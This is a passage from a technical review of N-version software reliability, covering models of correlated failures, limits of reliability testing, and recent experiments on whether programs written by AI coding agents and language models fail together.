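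Bishop and a colleague also found that a program's logic can make versions' failures dependent even if their internal mistakes are independent. Suppose an output is true if any one of several conditions is true. A version that gets one condition wrong still gives the right output if another is true, so the mistake becomes visible only when all the others are false. Bishop compares this to a shutter that opens for both versions at once because they receive the same input.

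Let P₀ be the probability that the shutter is open, and let a and b be the probabilities that two versions get a condition wrong. If these errors are independent of each other and of the shutter, then

P(first version fails) = aP₀

P(second version fails) = bP₀

P(both fail) = abP₀

If the versions failed independently, the last figure would be abP₀². The actual probability is larger by a factor of 1/P₀, however rare the internal errors are. If the shutter is open for one input in 100, the versions fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

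The launch interceptor program contains many such conditions, and Bishop estimates that this effect could increase joint failures by one or two orders of magnitude. He therefore suggests that the program may be something of a worst case. But this effect cannot fully explain dependent failures, because the inertial sensor program has little scope for such masking and its versions still failed together.

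The form of the output can also prevent joint failures. In the PODS programs, researchers switched individual faults on and off and measured how often each pair caused failures together. Some pairs never did, because one program's wrong outputs were always 1 and the other's were always 0, and only one of those values can be wrong on any given input.

### Several versions or one good version?

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that building several versions of a program can be better than building one good version, even though the versions' failures are dependent. He compared the gain from redundancy with the gain that better methods could bring to a single program.

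In the launch interceptor experiment, an average version failed on about 702 inputs in a million. If failures were independent, a majority vote of three such versions would fail on about 1.5. The average trio failed on about 37, which is 25 times worse than independence predicts but still 19 times better than one version. According to the Shape of Code post *Reliability via N-version programming?*, writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one. So a single version is the better choice only if tripling its budget makes it at least 19 times more reliable, and Hatton doubted that known methods could improve reliability that much.

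The same test applies to any project with a fixed budget. Suppose that tripling the spending on one program makes it three times more reliable. If three versions share that budget instead, each is three times less reliable than the single program. With a gain of 19, the three together are still about six times more reliable than the single program. With the gain of 4 that Bishop gives for the NASA programs, they are only a third more reliable. If tripling the spending instead makes one program nine times more reliable, three versions with a gain of 4 are less reliable than the single program.

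This calculation assumes that the gain is the same for cheap and expensive versions. Van der Meulen's results suggest that it isn't, since the gain from a pair changed greatly as he removed the poorer programs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* also notes that later studies with human programmers had much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson's, so a gain measured on their students' programs may not apply to professional ones.

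Others have reached the opposite conclusion from Hatton's. The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) accepts that additional versions improve reliability but argues that the gain is too small to be cost-effective compared with other kinds of fault tolerance. It cites a 2001 article in which Lui Sha almost always preferred that a developer with limited time and money write one reliable program rather than three that vote.

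Much of the disagreement is about how quickly a single program improves with more spending. Littlewood and colleagues argue that because testing has diminishing returns, making one version as reliable as a redundant pair may cost more than writing the second version. Van der Meulen saw a similar pattern at the Online Judge, where authors' programs improved with each submission but by less each time. This is good evidence against spending the whole budget on more testing, but weaker evidence against spending it on a better specification or a simpler design, which might prevent the mistakes that testing misses.

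Developing three versions of a program does not cost exactly three times as much as developing one. The versions need only one set of requirements, and developers can test them against each other. When researchers repeated the PODS project with this kind of testing, comparing the versions revealed 31 of 33 faults. But managing several teams costs more than managing one, and someone has to design the system that combines the versions' outputs.

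Bishop makes a simpler comparison, which he calls a gambling argument. If each version independently has probability f of being free of faults, the probability that at least two of three versions are fault-free is f²(3 − 2f), the same formula that Lyons and Vanderkulk used for triplicated hardware. Bishop assumes pessimistically that two faulty versions will always defeat the vote. Under that assumption, voting among three versions is no safer than using one when f is 0.5, but the risk is more than 30 times lower when f is 0.99. Redundancy therefore helps most when the versions are already good, which weakens the case for the early idea of combining cheap, poorly tested programs. Voting can still help with poorer versions if their faults do not cause failures on the same inputs.

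Spending more on the specification can prevent mistakes that would reach every version. Bishop warns that relying too much on diverse software may produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". Where possible, he prefers a second safety system that works differently and has its own requirements. He considers several versions reasonable for railway interlocking, where the requirements are well understood and there is no real alternative of that kind.

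Instead of a vote, a developer could pay for a check that detects wrong results. Walker and Caglayan calculated that with three versions like those in the NASA experiment, a recovery block, which uses such a check, would be more reliable than a majority vote if the check caught at least 80.5% of wrong outputs. They assumed that the check would fail independently of the programs, although the programs had not failed independently of each other. Van der Meulen found that simple checks built into contest programs reduced failures much less, and much less consistently, than a second version did. Whether a check matched the mistakes programmers had made was largely a matter of luck.

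Experience with systems in service has not settled the question either. In 2001 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no report of a catastrophic failure caused by software design faults in the safety-critical systems that used diverse versions. But they had too little public data to judge whether putting the same effort into other methods would have made those systems more reliable.

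## What can be known about one particular pair of programs?

The operator of a reactor or an aircraft has two programs and needs to know how often those two will fail together. The models and experiments so far mostly give averages over many possible pairs, and a particular pair can be far from the average.

### What separate failure rates leave open

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, give an example in which long experience has established the failure probabilities of two versions as PA = 0.001 and PB = 0.0005. In a million equally likely inputs, version A fails on 1,000 and version B on 500. If the two sets have no input in common, the versions never fail together. If A also fails on all 500 of the inputs that defeat B, they fail together with probability 0.0005, and A adds nothing. Therefore

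0 ≤ P(both fail) ≤ the smaller of PA and PB

If the two versions failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of 0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005, a thousandth of the upper limit of 0.0005. But the two separate rates give no reason to prefer that value to any other between 0 and the limit. Versions 8 and 20 in the launch interceptor experiment were at the upper limit for their own failure rates.

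A majority vote among three versions can fail more often than a single version. Suppose each version fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, and exactly one other version also fails on each of those inputs. The 3,000 failures are then spread over 1,500 inputs. Two versions fail on each, so the vote fails on all 1,500.

The joint failure rate is therefore a third quantity that needs its own estimate. The direct way to get one is to run both versions and count their joint failures. In *The Predictive Information Obtained by Testing Multiple Software Versions*, Lee and Eckhardt (1987) showed that this works well when joint failures are common. Their estimate for the average trio of launch interceptor programs was 37 failures per million inputs, with a standard error of only about 1.4 per million. But the estimate is for those 27 programs, and they expected it to vary considerably with a different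 set of programmers.

A more reliable pair may go through a long test without any joint failures. The test log also records how often each version failed alone, and Littlewood and colleagues asked whether using these counts would support a stronger claim. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible value of the joint failure rate and revises those probabilities using the test results. In the example, 10,000 inputs produce ten failures of version A, five of version B and no joint failures. The table shows the joint failure rate that an assessor could then be 95% sure the pair does not exceed.

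| Assessor's belief before the test | Counting only joint failures | Also using separate failures |
|---|---|---|
| All values from 0 to 0.0005 equally likely | 0.000286 | 0.000180 |
| Values near 0.00025 more likely | 0.000306 | 0.000269 |

The extra information helps, but the assessor's belief before the test matters about as much. Littlewood and colleagues also took the lack of joint failures as a sign of negative correlation, because they expected 2.5 under independence. That figure seems to be a mistake. Ten failures and five failures scattered independently over 10,000 inputs coincide 10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.005 times on average, so independent versions would almost certainly have had no joint failures either. The test could also miss a strong positive correlation. If A failed on a fifth of the inputs that make B fail, the two would fail together 200 times as often as under independence,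 but there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no joint failure in 10,000 inputs.

### Why testing cannot establish the rarest failure rates

Some systems have to be more reliable than any test could confirm. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered a system allowed a failure probability of only 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. With ten copies running at once, the first failure would take 114,000 years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

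One failure is also weak evidence. To tell this system from one that fails ten times as often, with only a small risk of error either way, the tester would have to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Extrapolating from a program's improvement during debugging does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six stages of debugging. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 17 faults to get below 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, even if the program handled only one input a minute. Exposing the last of these faults would take about 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at 1,000 times the normal speed.

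Suppose testing has shown that each of three diverse versions fails on one input in a million. If they fail independently, a majority vote fails with a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², per input. At one input per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without the assumption of independence, the probability could be anything from zero to about 0.005 per hour. (Butler and Finelli give an upper limit of 0.01, but that counts every failure of a single version as a failure of the vote.) In this example, assuming independence can therefore make the system look up to 500,000 times more reliable than it is.

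Checking that the two programs fail independently would mean showing that joint failures are as rare as the target requires, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system. Assuming independence to avoid that testing takes for granted that joint failures are rare, which is what needed to be shown.

In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Joint failures would occur about once in 10¹⁰ hours if the versions failed independently, but they occur once in 10⁷ hours. In 100 years of testing, engineers would see each version fail about nine times and would have a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might well conclude that the versions fail independently, and so greatly overestimate the system's reliability.

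Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for extremely reliable ones. The same applies to any more elaborate formula for the correlation. Butler and Finelli claimed only that nobody can measure such low failure rates by experiment, not that redundant systems are unreliable. The one hope they saw was a formula that would give the system's failure rate using only quantities that moderate testing can measure.

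### What debugging does to a pair

Testing reveals faults that developers then correct, so it changes the programs as well as measuring them. Correcting one fault can make a program work on many inputs, including some that nobody tested. Each version becomes more reliable, but the two versions' remaining failures may become more alike.

Popov and Littlewood modelled this by treating the set of tests as another random draw. Let ξ(x, t) be the probability that a randomly drawn version still fails on input x after its developers have run test set t and corrected every fault it exposed. Let ζ(x) be the average of ξ(x, t) over all the test sets the developers might have used. The basic model assumes that a perfect judge recognizes every wrong output and that corrections always work.

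If two versions built by the same method get separate test sets, the probability that both still fail on x is

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)²

If they share a test set, it is the average of ξ(x, t)², which equals

P(both fail on x) = ζ(x)² + variance of ξ(x, t) between test sets

The variance appears because a test set that misses a fault in one version is likely to miss a similar fault in the other. For example, suppose a version has a 0.1 probability of failing on a certain input before it is tested. Half of the possible test sets would expose any fault that causes this failure, and the other half would expose none.

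| Testing | One version fails | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| One test set for each version | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 5% |
| One shared test set | 0.05 | 0.005 | 10% |
| Both versions run both test sets | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 10% |

Testing each version on its own test set gives a more reliable pair than testing both on one shared set. Running both sets on both versions gives a pair as reliable as separate testing does and makes each version twice as reliable, even though the versions then fail together four times as often as independence predicts. If all corrections work, running both sets on both versions can never make the pair less reliable than separate testing would, because it removes every fault that separate testing would have removed.

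Popov and Littlewood therefore based the choice between shared and separate tests on cost. If preparing tests is expensive and running them is cheap, both versions should run all the tests. If running them is the main expense, each version should have its own tests. When the versions come from different development methods, the variance becomes a covariance. If the covariance is negative, sharing a test set is better than using separate ones, but Popov and Littlewood did not know how realistic that case was.

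Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, reached a similar result by counting faults instead of failing inputs. He assumed both teams draw their mistakes from the same pool. The proportion of faults the two versions share stays about the same if testing removes faults from both in the same order, but it falls along with the number of faults if testing removes them at random from each.

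This requires that tests find common mistakes as easily as rare ones. If tests find the rare ones first, the remaining faults are more likely to be shared, as Knight and Leveson suspected. Bishop's limited data suggested little connection between how common a mistake was and how often it caused failures.

If the shared proportion, β, stays constant, the gain from a second version levels off at about 1/β as the versions improve. Bishop pointed out that this fits the gain of about 100 from van der Meulen's contest programs, which corresponds to a β of about 0.01.

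A perfect judge is rarely available, so developers may instead compare the versions' outputs, which is called back-to-back testing. When Lee and Eckhardt proposed using it to measure reliability, they had to assume that versions very rarely give the same wrong answer.

Popov and Littlewood considered the worst case, in which versions always give the same wrong answer when they fail together. Suppose A fails on 1,000 inputs in a million and B on 500, with 50 in common. If developers correct every failure they find by comparing the two versions' outputs, and nothing else changes, both versions will still fail on those 50 inputs. A will fail a twentieth as often as before and B a tenth as often, but they will fail together just as often, and comparing their outputs will reveal no more failures.

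Comparison can reveal more in real projects, because a fault that causes some of the 50 joint failures may also cause a failure that the comparison detects. In the repeated PODS project, the comparison revealed nearly all the faults. But a long run without disagreements does not show that the versions rarely give the same wrong answer.

### Estimating joint failures by inserting faults

Engineers can also put faults into the two finished programs on purpose and see which inputs then fail. Chen and May (2014), in *A Diversity Model Based on Failure Distribution*, proposed this as a way to support safety claims about a particular pair. Let a(x) be the probability that program A fails on input x, averaged over the faults it might contain and weighted by how likely each fault is. If b(x) is the same for program B, then

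P(both fail) = Σ Q(x) a(x) b(x)

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula, but it averages over faults these two programs might contain rather than over programs other teams might have written.

Chen and May tried the method on a short C program for the Online Judge problem about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. They used two copies of the program to represent two versions and inserted 105 different faults. They then calculated how much more reliable the pair would be than one program, first with 2,500 possible inputs and then with 10,000.

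| Faults included | Gain with 2,500 inputs | Gain with 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| All 105 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Those causing failure on under 10% of inputs | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Those causing failure on under 1% of inputs | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Those causing failure on under 0.1% of inputs | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The last row is the most relevant to safety-critical software, because testing would remove the larger faults. With 2,500 inputs, only two of the inserted faults were this small. Both made the program fail on the same single input, so the second copy added no protection. However, two copies of one program are not very diverse, so these gains are weak evidence of what separate teams could achieve.

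Another weakness is that nobody knows whether the inserted faults resemble the ones programmers leave behind, or how likely each one is. A misunderstood requirement, for example, may look nothing like an altered line of code. Multiplying a(x) by b(x) also assumes that the fault in one program is unrelated to the fault in the other. If both teams misread the same sentence, the real joint failure rate will be higher than the estimate. Fault insertion therefore accounts for how particular programs turn faults into failures, but it replaces the assumption that failures are independent with an assumption that faults are independent.

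### Using a channel that may have no faults

The nuclear reactor at Sizewell B has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought they could plausibly claim it had no mistakes. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its design might be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) showed in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* how to combine a failure rate for a complex channel with the probability that a simple one is perfect.

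By "perfect" they mean that the channel will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. Let pA be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on the next input. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one input on which it would fail. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. So

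P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect)

= P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect)

= pA × pB

The first line is pessimistic because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The last step holds because, once pA is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails on the next input.

That step would be wrong for two ordinary channels, because a failure of B suggests that the next input is difficult. But whether B is perfect does not depend on the next input, so knowing that B is imperfect does not suggest that the next input is difficult.

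If A fails once in 10,000 inputs and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is one in a million. Confirming that bound directly would take about 100 times as many failure-free inputs as confirming A's failure rate.

The value of pB cannot come from testing alone. Littlewood and Rushby suggest basing it on a formal specification, a proof that the program meets that specification, and tests without failures. A single failure or discovered fault refutes the claim of perfection, and they say that developers must then replace the whole channel. Even a valid proof is not enough, because the specification could be wrong. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* notes that the probability of perfection is also useful for a single system that must work without failure throughout its life. A perfect system never fails, so the chance that a system runs for its lifetime without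 failure is at least the probability that it is perfect.

The bound applies only to systems that are safe if either channel works, so it does not cover a majority vote. It also covers only failures to act. Either channel could shut a reactor down unnecessarily, and Littlewood and Rushby analyse that risk separately. The estimate of pA must come from tests in which each kind of input is as frequent as it is in operation, which is hard to arrange if attackers choose the inputs.

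Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. If A fails during testing, an assessor may suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Multiplying the assessor's separate estimates would then underestimate the chance that both fail.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that the channels share a serious problem, such as a mistaken requirement or faulty common equipment. They assume that the system will certainly fail if such a problem exists. If C accounts for every link between the assessor's doubts, then approximately

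P(system fails) ≤ C + PA × PB

where PA and PB are the assessor's estimates of pA and pB. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a value of 10⁻⁵ for C, in line with British practice for nuclear systems, and consider 10⁻⁴ about the lowest value of PA that testing can support. If PB is 0.01, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing PB to 0.001 lowers it only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, because almost all the remaining risk comes from problems that the channels share.

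## Do programs written by AI coding agents fail together?

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Producing them costs far less with a coding agent, a language model connected to tools for writing, running and correcting code. Agents could therefore make N-version programming affordable, but the versions are useful only if they don't all contain the same mistakes. Ron and colleagues tested whether they do by repeating Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with agents in place of the students.

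### The launch interceptor again

Each agent received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing real numbers, but no suggested algorithm. Five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) ran 23 models between them, and each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust.

Of these 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed an acceptance test of 200 random cases, like the one used in 1986. Twelve of the others produced no usable program, five produced one that crashed immediately, and four produced one that gave a wrong answer. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. They judged failures as in 1986, but against a reference program they had written in Python and checked with 82 tests.

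Twenty-seven of the agents' programs never failed, and the worst failed on 10,469 inputs. The average was 387, compared with 702 for the students' programs. Like the students' programs, the agents' programs did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, which is 29 standard deviations above the 115 expected under independence.

### One set of 419 inputs

Ron and colleagues also counted joint failures within each language and found 419 each for Pascal, Python and Rust. This suggests that the same inputs caused failures in all three languages.

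The published totals are detailed enough to work out how the failures must be distributed, although the distribution itself was not reported. Eighteen programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of them fail on no other inputs, one also fails on about 550 others, and one is the worst program. Two other programs both fail on the same ten inputs, and another fails on about 435 inputs that every other program handles correctly. The remaining 27 never fail.

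We can check this against the results for majority votes. There are 17,296 ways to choose three of the 48 programs. A vote fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its three programs are among the 18. This is true of 4,590 trios with exactly two such programs and 816 trios with three, so the average number of failures is

419 × (4,590 + 816) / 17,296 ≈ 130.96

The two programs that share ten failures add another 0.03, bringing the total to 130.99 failures per million inputs, exactly the published mean. The reconstruction also matches the published count of 11,844 trios that never fail. If the programs failed independently, the average trio would fail on only about 0.3 inputs in a million.

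The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* gives slightly different counts for the same experiment, with 426 joint failures in Pascal and 424 in each of the other languages. The reconstruction fits the paper's figures but may not exactly fit the underlying data files. However, the blog post's counts are also nearly equal across languages, as we would expect if most joint failures come from one set of inputs.

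In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the difficulty θ(x) is about 18/48, or 0.375, on each of the 419 inputs and close to zero almost everywhere else. Their formula for a vote of three, 3θ² − 2θ³, gives about 133 failures per million, slightly above 131 because it allows the same program to appear twice in a trio. Since θ is below 0.5, adding versions reduces failures, but slowly. By the same arithmetic, a vote of five would fail on about 111 inputs per million and a vote of seven on about 95.

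### Were the agents' failures more alike than the students'?

Joint failures were about four times as common as independence predicts for the agents' programs and about ten times as common for the students' programs. Comparing these ratios misleadingly makes the agents' programs look more independent.

One very faulty program accounts for most of the 115 expected joint failures. It failed 10,469 times, and the other 47 programs failed 8,128 times in total. Pairs that include the worst program therefore contribute 10,469 × 8,128 / 1,000,000, or about 85, of the expected joint failures. Removing it would lower the expected number to about 31. The observed number would remain 429, because at least two other programs fail on each of those 429 inputs.

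The count of 429 also doesn't show how many programs fail on each input, since an input counts once whether two programs fail on it or 18 do. Counting the joint failures of each pair gives a better comparison. The agents' pair figure in this table comes from the reconstruction.

| Per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of an average program | 702 | 387 |
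| Joint failures of an average pair | 13 | 57 |
| Failures of an average majority vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Gain from a pair | 54 | 7 |
| Gain from a majority vote of three | 19 | 3 |

The average agent program was nearly twice as reliable as the average student program, but the average vote among three agent programs failed more than three times as often as the average vote among three student programs. The average pair of agent programs failed together about 380 times as often as p² predicts, compared with 26 times for the students. The two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, so the exact ratios mean little, but the difference is large enough to suggest that replacing people with agents made the programs more reliable and also more likely to fail together.

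Even the threefold reduction in failures from voting depends heavily on the worst program, which caused more than half of all the failures. It failed mostly on inputs that every other program handled correctly, so any two of the others could outvote it. Without that program, the average failure count would be 173 for a single version and 123 for a vote of three, so voting would reduce failures by a factor of only 1.4.

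### The wrong circle

The most common mistake was in two of the 15 launch conditions, numbers 9 and 14. Condition 9 is met if the radar data include three suitably spaced points that cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program needs to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumscribed circle, which passes through all three.

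The two circles are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but can be very different if it is flatter. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circumscribed circle, which passes through all three, has a radius of 13. If the radius limit is 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumscribed circle will output that they don't.

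This mistake appeared in programs from several agent systems and in all three languages, and it very likely caused the 419 shared failures. In the reconstruction, every Rust program that fails does so only on those inputs. Ron and colleagues found that the Rust programs went wrong only on conditions 9 and 14.

A program with such a basic error in its geometry can still be right more than 99.9% of the time. One reason is that condition 9 is true if any suitable set of three points fails to fit, so misjudging one set makes no difference if another set really doesn't fit. Bishop compared this masking effect to a shutter. Masking also makes the error hard to find by testing, because a program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

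Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is a fair description of another problem, in conditions 3 and 10, which concern the angle formed by three points. A program can compare the interior angle with π − ε, or compare the angle on the other side with π + ε. The comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different answers in very close cases because the supplied function has limited precision. Some of the programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason. ORA had similarly suspected that some of the failures counted in the original experiment were disagreements between valid calculations.

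The circle condition, however, is not ambiguous. The specification could have included a warning about flat triangles, but it stated the condition clearly, and many agents implemented a different one. In the reconstruction, at most ten of the 429 coincident failures can have come from the angle comparison or anything else outside the shared set of 419.

Using different languages did little to prevent the circle mistake. By the same arithmetic, it affected eight of the 17 Rust programs, five of the 13 Pascal programs and five of the 18 Python programs. Results varied more between agent systems, since none of the 11 accepted programs from Codex failed. But the experiment covered only one problem, with one attempt per model and language, so it can't show whether Codex would do as well on another specification. The launch interceptor problem has also been in the research literature for decades.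 Models may have learned from the same discussions or solutions, which could have improved their programs but also given them the same mistakes.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers many more problems. Rodrigo Nogueira and colleagues started with 1,651 programming-contest problems and removed those that were too easy, too hard or too short to reveal much about shared failures, which left 224. Twelve models wrote solutions in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. The researchers used three styles of prompt: a plain instruction, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of language and prompt style, or 900 programs per problem across all the models. The models wrote each program in a single response, without the chance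 to run and correct it that an agent could have.

Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 20 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Each program first had to pass three basic tests, and 41% did not. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed some of the others.

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes. They counted a vote as reliable on a problem only if it gave the right answer on every test. On average, single programs had a reliability of 0.88, votes of three 0.90 and votes of five 0.91. (The 0.88 is surprisingly high, since only about two-thirds of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others. The reliability figures may leave out the edge cases.)

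To see how much of the potential benefit was lost, they compared the actual gain with the gain that independent failures would have given:

share of gain realized = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its members)

If single programs had a reliability of 0.88, and voting raised it to 0.91 but would have raised it to 0.95 with independent failures, the share of the expected gain achieved would be 0.03/0.07, or 0.43. A share of 1 would mean that voting worked as well as it would with independent failures.

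| Programs in the vote | Vote of three | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different models helped most. All 12 models gained more from voting with other models than from voting with more of their own programs. Using several programming languages helped less, as it had in van der Meulen's study of human contest programmers. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, so asking a model to be unconventional evidently did not make it fail on different tests.

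The gain from voting also depends on which models write the programs. A combination of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain in votes of three and 69% in votes of five. Programs from two of the smaller models, Ministral 3 and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, were less reliable in votes of five than on their own. This can happen when more than half of the programs the models would write fail on the same test, as in Eckhardt and Lee's examples.

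A vote that achieves a high share of the possible gain is not necessarily reliable. Votes among five programs from a single model had an average reliability of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for mixed votes. Nogueira and colleagues explain that the strongest models had more programs left after the basic tests, so they contributed more of the single-model combinations. The single-model votes therefore contained better programs, which made them more reliable even though voting improved those programs less.

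The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems by hand. On one problem about connected values in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Programs with the same misunderstanding can therefore fail on different tests, as the students' cosine mistake also showed. On another problem, 254 programs ran too slowly on large inputs, and four of the models wrote 209 of them.

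### What if some tests are simply harder?

The independence calculation in this study treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard, a limitation that Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge. Eckhardt and Lee's theorem implies that some of the gain would be lost even if the models had nothing in common except finding the same tests hard.

The effect can be large. Suppose a problem has ten tests, nine that every programmer passes and one that half of all programmers fail. Any three programs that fail a test must fail the same one, so a vote among them fails too. But the baseline uses only each program's overall failure rate, which is one test in ten. It gives a vote of three a 0.972 chance of passing each test, and therefore a 0.75 chance of passing all ten. Comparing the actual vote with this baseline would show a large loss from dependence, even if the three programmers had worked independently.

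The same limitation affects the study's other measure, a score for how often two faulty programs fail the same tests. Suppose programs i and j fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests. If they fail independently and all tests are equally hard, the expected number of shared failures is FᵢFⱼ/T. The score z is the actual number minus the expected number, in standard deviations. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, which Nogueira and colleagues interpret as stronger correlation there.

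Part of this increase comes from the number of tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests always have a score of √(T − 1), which is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 20. The averages are roughly 68% and 77% of these maximums, respectively. The programs' failures seem more alike on edge cases, but by less than the averages suggest. Separating the edge cases is a sensible way to allow for difficulty, though tests within each group can still differ in how hard they are.

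The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because votes within one model and votes across models involve the same tests. Votes across models realize 0.44 of the gain and votes within one model realize 0.27, a difference that difficulty common to all models cannot easily explain. Each model must also have weaknesses of its own. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, each model has its own difficulty function, and using two models replaces the variance of one function with the covariance of two, which is smaller but still clearly positive.

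This comparison cannot show why different models have trouble with the same tests. Some tests may be inherently difficult, or several models may have learned the same misconception from similar training data. Training the models on different data might correct a shared misconception, but it would not make an inherently difficult test easy. It takes other experiments to show whether separately trained models also share errors when they answer questions or make forecasts.

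### Rewriting a program that already exists

Language models can also produce versions by rewriting an existing program. Ron, Gaspar and colleagues (2024), in *Galápagos*, took 30 short C functions from widely used cryptography and multimedia software. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 variants of each, half in C and half in another language, Go. An automatic checker then tried to prove that each variant always gives the same result as the original, and it succeeded for 170 of the 600. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 234.)

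The method was meant to protect against compiler bugs, which may affect one version of a function but not another. The finished program runs several variants and stops if they disagree. It cannot correct a mistake in the original function, because the proof guarantees that every variant has the same mistake. The method assumes that the original is right, so it does not address whether programmers fail independently.

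The results also show that passing ordinary tests can be weak evidence that two programs are equivalent. Of the 300 variants in C, 248 passed the tests that came with the software, but the checker could confirm fewer than 100 as equivalent to the original. Some of the others may have been correct but too complicated to prove. But the checker found inputs on which at least one variant that had passed the tests gave a different answer from the original.

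### Is it worth writing several versions with AI?

Ron and colleagues describe their experiment as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that current models fall short of the independence the method requires. The two teams' results conflict less than their conclusions do, because each team compared voting with a different alternative.

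Ron and colleagues found that a vote was about three times more reliable than an average program. Nogueira and colleagues also found a gain over the average, but they compared votes with the strongest single model as well. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the best combination of two models, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. Among the launch interceptor programs, a single Codex program would also have beaten the average vote.

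The fair comparison depends on what a developer knows in advance. If one model is reliably the best at a certain kind of work, adding programs from weaker models may do more harm than good. But when nobody knows which model will misunderstand a new specification, a vote protects against picking the wrong one. This protection is useful when extra versions are easy to produce, but it is much less than the benefit originally claimed for the method.

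Cheap versions may also be more useful for finding mistakes than for voting. According to the reconstruction, when at least one program in a trio of launch interceptor programs has the circle mistake, all three have it only 6% of the time. In the other 94% of these trios, the programs disagree on those 419 inputs. A developer who ran one of the disagreeing trios on 10,000 random inputs would have a better than 98% chance of seeing the disagreement, and could then find and correct the mistake before using any of the programs. Like any back-to-back testing, this would miss mistakes that all three versions share.

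Another option is to stop whenever the versions disagree, as *Galápagos* does. On average, a trio would then give a wrong answer on about 20 inputs per million instead of 131, assuming that programs with the same mistake give the same wrong output. It would also stop on about 1,000 inputs per million, which a railway could tolerate better than an aircraft.

The benefit also depends on the selection method when the aim is to get one correct program. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, combined ten fairly small models to write or repair programs. If a problem counts as solved when at least one model solved it, the group solved up to 83% more problems than the best single model. But choosing the programs that most resembled the others often meant choosing a mistake that several models had made. Selecting a varied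 set of candidates worked much better, reaching up to 95% of what a perfect selection would have achieved. In these experiments, tests determined whether any of the selected programs worked. A varied set is therefore valuable when such tests are available, whereas voting is a way to choose a program without them.

Using AI to write several versions of a program does not make the specification any more reliable. *Jas* (Hickey, 2026) presents five AI-assisted versions of a drawing application as a revival of N-version programming. Jones (2026) responded on a mailing list for safety engineers, in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, that the problem of correctness had moved from the code to the specification. Under the same title, Thomas (2026) added that Hickey had not claimed high dependability, and that different language models may share weaknesses, as people taught in similar ways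 do. Thomas hoped for more research before anyone declared the technique adequate for safety applications.

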